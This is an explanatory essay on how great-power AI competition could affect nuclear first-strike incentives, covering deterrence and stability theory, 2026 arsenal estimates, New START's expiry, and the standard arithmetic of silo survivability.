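# AI Competition Between Great Powers and the Risk of First Strikes on Nuclear Arsenals

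## What keeps nuclear-armed rivals from striking first?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the defender could still carry it out after being attacked. An aggressor able to destroy every enemy weapon in a first strike would have no retaliation to fear, so the number of weapons that would survive matters more than the total. Nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked is called a second strike. A second strike is secure if enough weapons would survive to do unacceptable damage to the attacker.

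The United States, Russia and China have spent decades trying to ensure that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Some scholars think artificial intelligence could undo that work, for instance by finding hidden missile launchers in satellite images. Others expect deterrence to hold, because submarines and scattered launchers are very hard to destroy all at once. Still others worry mostly about fear, haste and error, because a government may act as dangerously when it wrongly believes its weapons are vulnerable as when they really are.

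### Reasons to strike first

Counterforce targeting aims at an enemy's nuclear forces and their command system, while countervalue targeting aims at cities and industry. The same warhead can serve either purpose, depending on whether it is aimed at a missile silo in Montana or at Chicago. Strategists have argued over which approach makes more sense almost since the bomb was invented. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie treated atomic bombs as weapons for use against cities, while William Borden held that an attacker should strike the enemy's nuclear forces first and could leave the cities for later. The logical extreme of Borden's reasoning is the disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy or disable all of a rival's means of nuclear retaliation.

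A government may consider striking first for either of two motives, which people often confuse. It attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike. In June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Israeli leaders said they expected an attack, though historians still argue over whether one was coming. A government attacks preventively when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects to be weaker later. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb and was years from building one. AI could plausibly strengthen both motives, since a false alarm from a warning system might prompt a preemptive attack and a rival's growing lead in technology might prompt a preventive one.

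### What stability means

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that having nuclear weapons is not enough to deter an attack, because a force that an enemy could destroy by surprise may invite one. In *Surprise Attack and Disarmament* (1959), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that equality between the two sides matters less than stability, meaning that neither could strike first and destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Schelling accepted the odd implication that weapons good only for hitting cities are reassuring, while accurate weapons that can destroy missiles are dangerous because they reward the side that strikes first.

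In the narrow sense, strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. People also use the phrase for the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers or, more loosely, for an international order unlikely to produce a war. American officials mostly use the narrow sense, while Russian officials switch among all three. Chinese officials have at times declined to apply the term to China at all, arguing that stability presupposes a nuclear balance that China lacks. Only the narrow sense bears directly on first strikes. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war remains possible in a stable situation but should come only by deliberate choice. Stability may even make small wars more likely if rivals feel sure that neither side will let such a war turn nuclear.

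Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more or different weapons in response to a rival's. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* gives the example of the British battleship Dreadnought, which set off a naval race with Germany that lasted until the First World War. James Acton, a scholar of nuclear policy, sees the two kinds of stability as the same concern on different timescales. A government afraid that its rival might strike first can launch within minutes or days, put its forces on alert within hours or days, move weapons closer over months (as the Soviet Union did in Cuba in 1962), or spend years building a larger arsenal.

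### How the three arsenals would survive

A nuclear force can survive an attack through hardening, concealment or numbers. Hardening means enclosing a missile in enough concrete and steel, as in an underground silo, that only a very close explosion destroys it. Concealment means keeping the enemy from knowing where a weapon is. Mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire missiles, have little armour and survive by moving and hiding, as missile submarines do under water. Numbers help because an attacker must use at least one warhead on each target, and because a few weapons may survive even a well-planned attack through luck or error.

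Each way of protecting nuclear weapons from a first strike has a weakness. Silos don't move, so anyone with satellite photographs can map them. A mobile launcher or a submarine is easy to destroy once found. Bombers on an airfield are neither hardened nor hidden, so they have to take off before the attack arrives. The main argument for keeping more than one of these types is that an attacker then has to solve several unrelated problems within the same hour.

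The most widely used public estimates of nuclear forces come from a small group of researchers who work from official statements, budgets and satellite images. The warhead, submarine and bomber figures below are for January 2026 and come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*. The numbers of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos and on mobile launchers are sums of entries in two tables, one in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* and one in *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (both Kristensen and colleagues, 2026).

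| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads deployed on missiles or at bases | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| ICBM launchers in silos | 400 | 126 | 343 |
| ICBM launchers that move | 0 | 198 | 132 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

The United States relies most on its submarines to deter a first strike. According to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), they carry about 970 of its deployed warheads, compared with 400 on land-based missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation places those missiles in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, and considers the fixed position of their silos a vulnerability. An enemy who destroyed all the land-based missiles would still face the submarines at sea, so American retaliation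 depends above all on those submarines staying hidden.

Russia relies most on land-based missiles. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 892 of its deployed warheads are on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. More than half of its ICBMs are on mobile launchers. Like the United States, Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to fire within minutes.

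China's case is the hardest to assess. For decades its deterrent rested on a small force, much of it hidden. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, judge that with launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, it is "impossible" for even a large nuclear power to prevent some retaliation. This strong claim rests on the assumption that an attacker could neither seal the tunnels nor follow the launchers once they come out. Better sensors and image analysis make that assumption less secure.

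Since 2020 China has built 320 missile silos in three northern desert fields, and it is adding 30 more in the mountains. The desert silos are roughly three kilometres apart and beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. Nobody outside China knows how many hold missiles. The Pentagon says more than 100 do. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, but they acknowledge that this does not settle the question. In 2024 they saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos, probably hiding repairs to lids that American intelligence had reported as faulty. The warhead total is also uncertain, since Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

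China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, so a surprise attack would catch most of the force unarmed. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack would more likely follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to join warheads to missiles. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, many at higher readiness. It also sees China's silos and new warning satellites as signs of a move towards launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed.

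### The end of New START

Until February 2026 a treaty limited the two largest arsenals. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, or 800 including those not deployed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* sets out. China was never a party. (The deployed totals in the table exceed 1,550 without proving a breach. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while the estimates include all the weapons kept at bomber bases and, for the United States, about 100 bombs in Europe.)

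The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) reports that, for the first time since 1972, no agreement limits how many strategic weapons the two countries deploy. The treaty's verification arrangements lapsed too. Before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the two sides had carried out 328 on-site inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications.

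In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently gave no answer before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. His administration then rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". Russia says it will stay within the limits as long as the United States does. Talks on a successor treaty that would include China look distant. According to RT's *Рябков* (2026), a Russian state-media report, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said on 20 November 2026 that he saw no basis yet for early three-way negotiations on disarmament.

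Without limits, Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent using weapons already in storage. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that loading them would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines, and several years for ICBMs. Knox warns that both countries' deployed forces could double within a few years. Either side could then aim more warheads at the other's silos. The loss of inspections may harm crisis stability as much, because each government must now estimate what it could once check, and cautious military planners tend to overestimate.

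### Where the AI competition stands

In its 2026 introduction to a project on AI and nuclear risk, Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the United States and China as global leaders in AI. It does not describe Russia that way, although it counts all three as nuclear "peers". A lead in AI research takes time to become a military lead because armed forces have to work a new capability into their training, doctrine and routines, and Perry World House expects that to go slowly.

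The three keep secret how much AI they already use in their nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to many systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, command posts and links through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. They explicitly assume that it mostly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that people still handle launch authority, targeting and crisis advice.

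Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to judge empirically how AI affects stability, but predicts that the more confidence a state has in its second strike, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. If that is right, the state most likely to take such risks is the one that trusts its deterrent least, whether or not it leads in AI. The Russian, Chinese and U.S. governments have shown some concern. In November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that their leaders then met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

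### Three ways to defeat retaliation

For a second strike to happen, some weapons must survive, an order must reach them, and their warheads must get through to the target. A technology can therefore defeat retaliation in three ways:

1. destroying the weapons before the defender fires them;
2. cutting off the orders to fire;
3. intercepting what the defender launches.

To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, an attacker must overcome whatever protects them. It mainly needs accuracy and enough warheads to destroy silos, but to destroy mobile launchers and submarines it must find them and track them until a weapon arrives. Most of the concern about AI is about this task, because the search involves more sensor data than human analysts can go through.

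If an attack cut off launch orders, no one would be entitled to fire the surviving missiles. In Russia, Kristensen and colleagues write, only the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff are believed to hold the briefcases that can authorise a launch, and one of the other two must co-sign the president's order. China also concentrates the decision at the top, in its Central Military Commission. An attacker might target the leaders or their links to the missiles, and American University raises the possibility of AI-assisted cyber operations against those links. To guard against losing them, Russia keeps three launchers whose missiles carry no warheads and serve as back-up transmitters of launch codes. Russia also said in its 2024 deterrence policy that it may use nuclear weapons if an enemy disables infrastructure on which its nuclear response depends, so an attack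 meant to prevent a Russian nuclear strike by disabling the command system could provoke one.

After a first strike, missile defences would have to intercept only the missiles that survived and whose crews received launch orders. A defence too limited to stop a full-scale attack might cope with this weakened retaliation, so a rival can see it as preparation for a first strike. In January 2025 Trump announced a large expansion of American air and missile defences under the name Golden Dome. Russian leaders had long before concluded that American missile defence would one day threaten their ability to retaliate, and Kristensen and colleagues list that belief among the apparent motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation.

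## When does fear of an attack become a reason to attack?

Two governments that both want peace can still go to war if each thinks the other is about to strike. The danger grows with the advantage of striking first, because a government that waits risks losing weapons it could have used.

### Reciprocal fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fears of this kind could feed on each other until two rational players attacked, although neither wanted war. He later made the paper a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a book first published in 1960. His example is a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would like to leave and the householder would like him to go, but either may shoot for fear that the other will. For two nuclear-armed states, A and B, the reasoning runs as follows:

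1. A fears that B may attack.
2. B knows this and realises that A might strike first in self-defence, so B has more reason to fear A than before.
3. A realises that B has grown more afraid and is therefore more likely to attack.
4. B works this out too, and so on.

When Schelling tried to reproduce this spiral mathematically, he found that players who calculate don't fall into it. He gave peace a value of 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering such an attack −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then added a fixed chance that each player would attack when it shouldn't, whether through madness, a mistake or a hidden preference for war, and assumed that both players knew these chances. If the chance is 20 percent on each side, choosing restraint is worth 0.64 and choosing to attack is worth 0.4, so neither player chooses to attack. At 80 percent, restraint is worth 0.04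 and attack 0.1, so both attack. When both chances are below 50 percent, second-guessing adds nothing to the original danger, because each player can see that the other has no good reason to attack. If even one player's chance is above 50 percent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well.

The spiral of fear returns when the players calculate less precisely. A nervous householder makes the burglar nervous, which frightens the householder further. Schelling thought a committee could behave in much the same way if its members had different breaking points and its decision depended partly on who was present to vote.

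Schelling also found a version of this problem in which warning systems trap perfectly rational governments. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse, and for a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid of a surprise attack will act on thinner evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and tends to relax its own standard of evidence, which leaves both in more danger. Schelling calculated that, under his assumptions, two equally trustworthy rivals who had to have identical systems would do best with no warning system at all. Otherwise, he suggested, the richer side might do well to pay for improvements to the other's system.

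### How likely must an attack seem?

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND and later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, supplied a simpler way to think about the decision. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced it to two options, waiting and striking. Let peace cost 0, striking first cost F, and suffering the enemy's first strike cost S. F consists mainly of the retaliation that the attacker expects. If the enemy will attack with probability p, waiting costs p × S on average, while striking costs F. Striking is the lesser loss when

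p > F/S

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". If F is 80 and S is 100, the threshold is 0.8. If better counterforce weapons cut F to 20, the threshold falls to 0.2. A government that sees a 30 percent chance of attack expects to lose 30 by waiting, so it would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though the enemy's intentions are the same in both and peace would be far better than either kind of war.

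More weapons can also make a country less safe by lowering its enemy's threshold for striking first. Ellsberg considered an American plan to put unprotected, immobile missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack would have destroyed most of them, so they would have added little to Soviet losses if the Soviet Union struck first. But they would have done great damage if the United States had fired first. If they raised S for the Soviet Union from 100 to 150 and left F at 80, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. The missiles would also have made an American first strike more attractive, giving Soviet leaders reason to think one more likely. Missile submarines had the opposite effect in Ellsberg's analysis, because they would survive to retaliate and so increased the losses the Soviet Union would suffer if it attacked the United States.

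One side's low threshold can endanger both. Suppose that A and B each see a 30 percent chance that the other will attack, and both have thresholds of 80 percent, so both wait. If B's weapons then become easy to destroy, A's threshold may drop to 20 percent, which gives A a reason to strike. B can work this out and now sees an attack as almost certain, so it has a reason to strike too, even though A's weapons are no easier to destroy than before.

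*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared how badly the United States and the Soviet Union would each fare by striking first and by waiting, given their forces at the time. It found no undue instability. It also warned that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and how they are based matter more.

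Schelling had made a related point with arithmetic. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker needs about 200 missiles to cut a force of 200 to that level, but about 2,400 to do the same to a force of 800. Larger arsenals on both sides can therefore make a disarming strike harder, provided the attacker can't destroy several missiles with one shot.

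### What the formula leaves out

Real leaders don't know F. Nobody has attempted a disarming strike on a large nuclear arsenal, and a planner's estimate of how many weapons would survive could be badly wrong. F also depends on what the enemy is doing. A strike would destroy fewer missiles if the enemy were already firing them than if it meant to wait. Schelling allowed for this in a footnote by expressing the threshold as odds, equal to the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the extra loss from wrongly holding back. If F is 20 and S is 100, but striking an enemy about to attack would mean a loss of 60, then wrongly holding back adds a loss of 40. The odds are 20 to 40, and the threshold rises from 0.2 to one third. If striking at that point would save nothing, no probability of an enemy attack short of certainty would justify it.

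Waiting may also bring better information. Suppose the government with F at 20, which sees a 30 percent chance of attack, will learn within an hour whether the threat is real. If the chance of an attack during that hour is only 5 percent, the expected loss from being attacked while waiting is 5. The government also has a 25 percent chance of discovering a real attack in preparation and striking first, which adds another 5. The total of 10 is half the expected loss from striking at once. If the chance of an attack within the hour is 20 percent, however, the expected loss from waiting is 22, and striking immediately looks better. Time to check an alarm can therefore matter as much as the number of weapons that would survive.

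A government has other choices besides waiting and striking. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) describes a crisis as a contest in which either side can back down at any point. An earlier paper, *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989), showed that a crisis can be completely stable even if there is an advantage to striking first, so that advantage alone does not make an attack likely.

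The largest simplification is to treat p, the probability of attack, as fixed. Fear raises it, as in Schelling's account of the burglar, and governments sometimes raise it on purpose. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one doesn't fully control, in the hope that the other side will find it intolerable and give way. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper on the way down, where nobody can be sure how close they are to slipping. If that is right, low thresholds make this old bargaining tactic much more dangerous. A government can frighten its rival with a 25 percent risk of attack without provoking an attack if the rival's threshold is 80 percent, but the same threat may start a war if the threshold is 20 percent.

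*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a more hopeful model, in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons dramatically reduces the probability of conventional war. A government that knows a border clash could turn nuclear has good reason to avoid the clash. But this depends on leaders recognising the danger early enough to stay out of crises altogether, since the formula still applies fully to any crisis that does break out.

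### Is a small chance of retaliation enough?

Many scholars think worry about thresholds is overdone because nuclear weapons have made major powers so vulnerable to each other that none could gain from attacking another. In *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Narang and colleagues), Caitlin Talmadge describes this view, known as the theory of the nuclear revolution, as the mainstream position and associates it with Kenneth Waltz, Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser. In *The meaning of the nuclear revolution* (1989), Jervis argued that the possibility of nuclear war had changed the meaning of war and the psychology of statesmen. He had earlier written an article titled "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter".

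The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes Waltz, who put the case most starkly, as writing that "not much is required to deter" and that a low probability of a highly destructive reply is sufficient. On this view, improvements in accuracy or surveillance change very little, because an attacker who destroyed 95 percent of a force of 400 warheads would still face the remaining 20, and no political aim is worth losing 20 cities.

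This argument is convincing for a leader who attacks for gain, but less so for one who attacks from fear. Suppose retaliation would cause a loss of 100 and has a 10 percent chance of happening, so F is 10. A leader who could otherwise have peace would be foolish to accept that expected loss. But a leader who sees a 20 percent chance of being attacked, with S at 100, expects to lose 20 by waiting, so a low probability of retaliation may not be enough to deter an attack.

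Waltz's work suggests that if both sides fear retaliation, neither should think an attack likely, so p stays too small to matter. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes his claim that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states "approaches zero". A sceptic about technology could add that no sane leader would trust an estimate of 10 percent. Both replies assume that leaders stay calm and read each other correctly, which Zatsepina disputes. She argues that Russian and Western officials understand deterrence differently, with the Russian tradition giving more weight to coercion and early escalation, and that AI tools built on these different assumptions could lead each side to misread the other. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces.

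Lieber and Press challenge the theory on different grounds in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They start from what Vieluf (2021), in *Review*, calls the nuclear puzzle: if nuclear weapons deter so well, why do nuclear-armed states still compete so intensely? Part of their answer is that an arsenal that is safe today may become vulnerable as technology improves. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that deterrence has to work in the worst circumstances, against an enraged or desperate enemy. He writes that academic theorists may accept a small chance of retaliation as sufficient, but nuclear-armed states have almost universally refused to rely on one for their own forces.

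### What the Cold War shows

The best evidence for Waltz and Jervis is that nobody attacked. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union in the 1950s and early 1960s, but it didn't strike, even during the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. China is perhaps a better test. As Press acknowledges, China kept a vulnerable arsenal for years and said it didn't need assured retaliation, yet no one tried to disarm it.

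The best evidence for Lieber and Press's view is the size of the arsenals the superpowers built. In 1969 McGeorge Bundy, a former American national security adviser, wrote that political leaders would recognise in advance that an action leading to the loss of even one of their cities was a "catastrophic blunder". Yet as Boyd (2016) observes, both superpowers still feared the other's first strike at the time, and some 20 years later each deployed more than 10,000 strategic weapons. If a few surviving weapons were enough to deter an attack, most of the spending on those arsenals was pointless. China, too, has since moved towards assured retaliation, which it once said it didn't need.

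Each theory explains a different part of the Cold War, so the history doesn't settle the matter. Jervis, who wrote *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*, could treat the whole arms race as evidence of bad policy. But if governments spent four decades acting as though the balance were delicate, it is hard to be confident that they would treat it as robust in a crisis. The arms race is also limited evidence for the critics, since it shows that governments were afraid but not that they were close to attacking. Deterrence may also have held partly because governments spent so much on protecting their weapons, in which case we can learn little from the Cold War peace about what would happen if that protection failed.

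*Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of Lieber and Press's book and three others, takes a middle position that seems about right. It accepts that the pressure to compete varies from state to state, but finds that the critics' own arguments still support the idea that fear of inadvertent escalation restrains nuclear powers from war. Technology can therefore matter a good deal to some governments without making a first strike attractive to most of them.

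### Real and perceived vulnerability

Leaders have to act on their own estimates of F, S and p, and they may misjudge their own forces or their rival's. A government that wrongly thinks it can disarm its rival underestimates F and may start a war that destroys its own country. If a government wrongly thinks its own weapons are vulnerable, it will expect to lose more from an enemy attack and think one more likely, so it will overestimate the danger of waiting.

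American fears in the 1970s are a well-documented case of the second mistake. The Soviet Union was modernising its missiles, and an influential group of American experts and politicians argued that it wanted to be able to carry out a successful first strike. In 1976 a panel known as Team B, formed to give an alternative reading of the intelligence, took much the same view, and its conclusions influenced official estimates of Soviet intentions. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the supposed capability was theoretical. The result of such an attack would have been highly uncertain, and the American forces left to retaliate would have been formidable.

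A government that thinks its weapons are vulnerable can protect them in several ways, most of which can alarm its rival. It can disperse its forces by sending mobile launchers out of their garrisons and submarines to sea. This makes them harder to destroy, but a government might also do it before attacking, so the rival has to decide whether the move is defensive. The government can also prepare to launch on warning, which leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false.

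A state can also delegate the authority to launch, so that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the semi-automated Soviet system Perimeter was meant to pass launch authority downward if an attack cut off the leadership. Russia has reportedly kept the system. In 2022 North Korea declared that a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such arrangements may deter an attack on the leadership, but they also make it possible for a junior officer or a faulty sensor to start a war that the leadership would have avoided.

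A rival doesn't need a new weapon that works to provoke these reactions. Press notes that even sceptics about AI's ability to find hidden missiles concede that the people who operate nuclear forces will become less confident that their weapons would survive. That could be enough to put more launchers on the road and more missiles on alert. But the Modern War Institute suggests that if AI also improves decoys and deception, persistent doubt about the nuclear balance could weaken the temptation to strike first, because an attacker could never be sure of having found every weapon, even as it encourages arms racing and more aggressive spying.

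## How likely is a missile in a silo to survive an attack?

An attacker knows where a silo is, so the missile inside survives only if the attacking warhead explodes too far away or never arrives. Weapons analysts use a short formula to estimate how often missiles would survive, but they have disagreed for more than forty years about how much an attacker could rely on the estimate.

### What destroys a silo

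A silo is an underground concrete tube with a heavy door on top. Engineers measure its hardness by the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure. American silos can withstand about 2,000 psi, more than 130 times normal air pressure.

A nuclear explosion would probably wreck the missile without crushing the silo. Snyder (2024) explains in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* that the blast wave hits the ground so hard that the silo lurches sideways and the missile strikes the inside wall. To protect the missile, engineers hang it in shock absorbers and leave a gap around it. American silos are limited to 2,000 psi of blast pressure more by how much movement the shock absorbers and gap can handle than by the strength of the concrete. Analysts still use blast pressure because it is easy to calculate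 and is a good guide to how violently the ground will move.

Snyder gives a standard approximation for the pressure P, in psi, at a distance r from a nuclear explosion on the ground:

P = 3300 × (Y/r³) + 192 × √(Y/r³)

Y is the yield, or explosive power, in megatons, and r is in thousands of feet. The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which P still reaches the silo's hardness. Against a 2,000 psi silo, it is about 370 metres for a one-megaton warhead and 300 metres for a 550-kiloton warhead. Yield and distance enter the equation only as Y/r³, so doubling the lethal radius takes eight times the yield.

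Outsiders know much less about Russian and Chinese silos. Snyder puts Russian ones at 900 to 1,500 psi, based on archival research about Soviet silos in 1985, and assumes that Chinese ones are no harder. But *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) reports that the American military assumes some Russian silos can withstand 10,000 psi or more. A 100-kiloton warhead has a lethal radius of about 170 metres against a 2,000 psi silo but only 100 metres against a 10,000 psi one, so an attacker who mistook the harder silo for the softer one would wrongly expect a warhead landing 150 metres away to destroy it.

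### Why accuracy matters more than yield

Analysts describe a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the average point of impact within which half the warheads fall. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, one warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo. More generally, if the shots scatter randomly around the target, the kill probability k of one warhead is

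k = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/CEP)²)

and the chance that at least one of N warheads destroys the silo is

1 − (1 − k)^N

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) applied this to a Soviet attack on the 1,000 Minuteman missile silos, the case that most worried American planners at the time. The best Soviet warheads had a yield of about 550 kilotons and an estimated CEP of 250 metres.

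1. The lethal radius is 300 metres, or 1.2 times the CEP. The square of 1.2 is 1.44, and 0.5 to the power 1.44 is 0.37, so one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo.
2. Two warheads have an 86 percent chance, since 1 − 0.37² is 0.86.
3. If only 75 percent of the missiles work, the chance for one warhead drops to 47 percent and the chance for two drops to 72 percent.

The last figure matched the 70 to 75 percent that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were quoting.

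Halving the CEP to 125 metres makes the lethal radius 2.4 times the CEP. The square of 2.4 is 5.76, which gives one reliable warhead a 98 percent chance of destroying the silo. Doubling the yield instead would raise the chance only from 63 to about 80 percent. The older warhead would need eight times its yield, or 4.4 megatons, to match the more accurate one. Improvements in guidance therefore alarmed planners more than increases in yield did.

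### Could an attacker count on these figures?

American planners were unsure how accurate Soviet missiles were, so their usual estimates assumed the worst for the United States. Bunn and Tsipis thought this was the wrong approach, because a Soviet planner considering an attack would have had to assume the worst for the Soviet Union, and the attack looked much less promising under that assumption.

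The formula holds only if warheads scatter around the target itself. A whole group may land off to one side if the attacker has misplaced a missile field on the map or misjudged the local winds or the pull of gravity along the route. Analysts call this offset bias. Random errors average out over 2,000 warheads, but an error shared by every warhead aimed at a field does not. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that a bias under about 100 metres would hardly matter, but that one of 185 metres would cut the share of silos destroyed from 72 to 62 percent, and one of 280 metres would cut it to 50 percent.

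Missiles were also tested too few times to measure their reliability precisely. The United States typically flew a new missile 25 to 30 times as it entered service and five to ten times a year after that. If 21 of 28 flights succeed, the estimated reliability is 75 percent, but the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower. Test conditions also differed from those of a war. American warheads came down over a Pacific lagoon where the air is among the calmest in the world, and most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. Nobody has exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so even American estimates of how strong American silos are rest on theory and on tests of scale models with chemical explosives.

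The middle column below gives Bunn and Tsipis's results for two warheads per silo. The right-hand column shows the same calculation with the CEP halved, except for its last entry, which is their own forecast.

| Assumption | Silos destroyed, CEP 250 m | Silos destroyed, CEP 125 m |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent of missiles work, no surprises | 72% | 93% |
| CEP 10 percent worse than expected | 66% | 92% |
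| Reliability 10 percent worse | 67% | 89% |
| Effective yield 25 percent lower | 66% | 92% |
| Silos 20 percent harder | 68% | 93% |
| All of these, with mild fratricide | 45% | over 80% |

Fratricide, in the last row, means that one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next warhead. If two warheads reach a silo together, radiation from the first to explode destroys the second. If the second comes a few seconds later, it flies into a fireball, violent winds and debris. A warhead falls through the atmosphere at about six kilometres a second, so hitting a particle of a few grams would probably destroy it. Particles that large can take 20 minutes to settle. Finer dust stays up longer and wears away the warhead's nose, which makes it less accurate. Bunn and Tsipis assumed a ten-minute gap, the loss of only 5 percent of the second wave and a doubling of re-entry errors. These assumptions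 alone cut the result from 72 to 65 percent.

Waiting for the dust to clear creates a worse problem for the attacker, because the defender can launch in the meantime. A missile leaving its silo moves slowly enough to pass through a cloud that would ruin an incoming warhead. The defender could fire from every silo that the first wave had failed to reach, which would lower the result to 56 percent. The attacker could try to prevent these launches by exploding more warheads over the field at intervals, if it had enough to spare. Even if no more missiles escaped, a third wave would raise the worst case only from 45 to 57 percent, and the Soviet Union would use 1,000 warheads to destroy about 250.

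Bunn and Tsipis concluded that a Soviet attack would probably have destroyed between 50 and 90 percent of American land-based missiles. In *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (1985) likewise judged most estimates of American losses greatly exaggerated, and thought it just as unclear whether an American strike on Soviet silos would succeed. Such doubts would do more to restrain a leader who hopes to gain by attacking than one who already expects to be attacked.

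### What better accuracy has changed

Bunn and Tsipis warned that their reassuring conclusion might not last. Missile accuracy had been doubling roughly every seven years, and they expected the Soviet Union to halve its CEP by the late 1980s or the 1990s. They had estimated a CEP of about 250 metres for the Russian SS-18. Snyder now uses 120 metres, although nobody outside Russia can be sure of the figure.

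Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is steadily weakening the protection of nuclear arsenals. In their view, accurate weapons defeat hardening, better sensors threaten concealment (including that of mobile launchers), and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer targets to destroy. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article, puts the chance that an American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent in 2017. Submarine-launched missiles improved so much because a missile fired from a moving vessel needs an accurate fix on its starting position and speed, which older navigation couldn't provide. The change also reduces warning time, because a submarine can fire from much closer to its target than a land-based missile can.

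*New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange about Lieber and Press's broader thesis, opens with the objection that they gave no technically valid basis for applying it to American missile submarines. Their case is much stronger for silos, but an attacker still could not be certain of destroying every one. If each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo and failures are independent, two warheads have a 99 percent chance. Lieber and Press think an attacker could plausibly eliminate 200 silos. With two warheads aimed at each, two missiles would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only about 13 percent.

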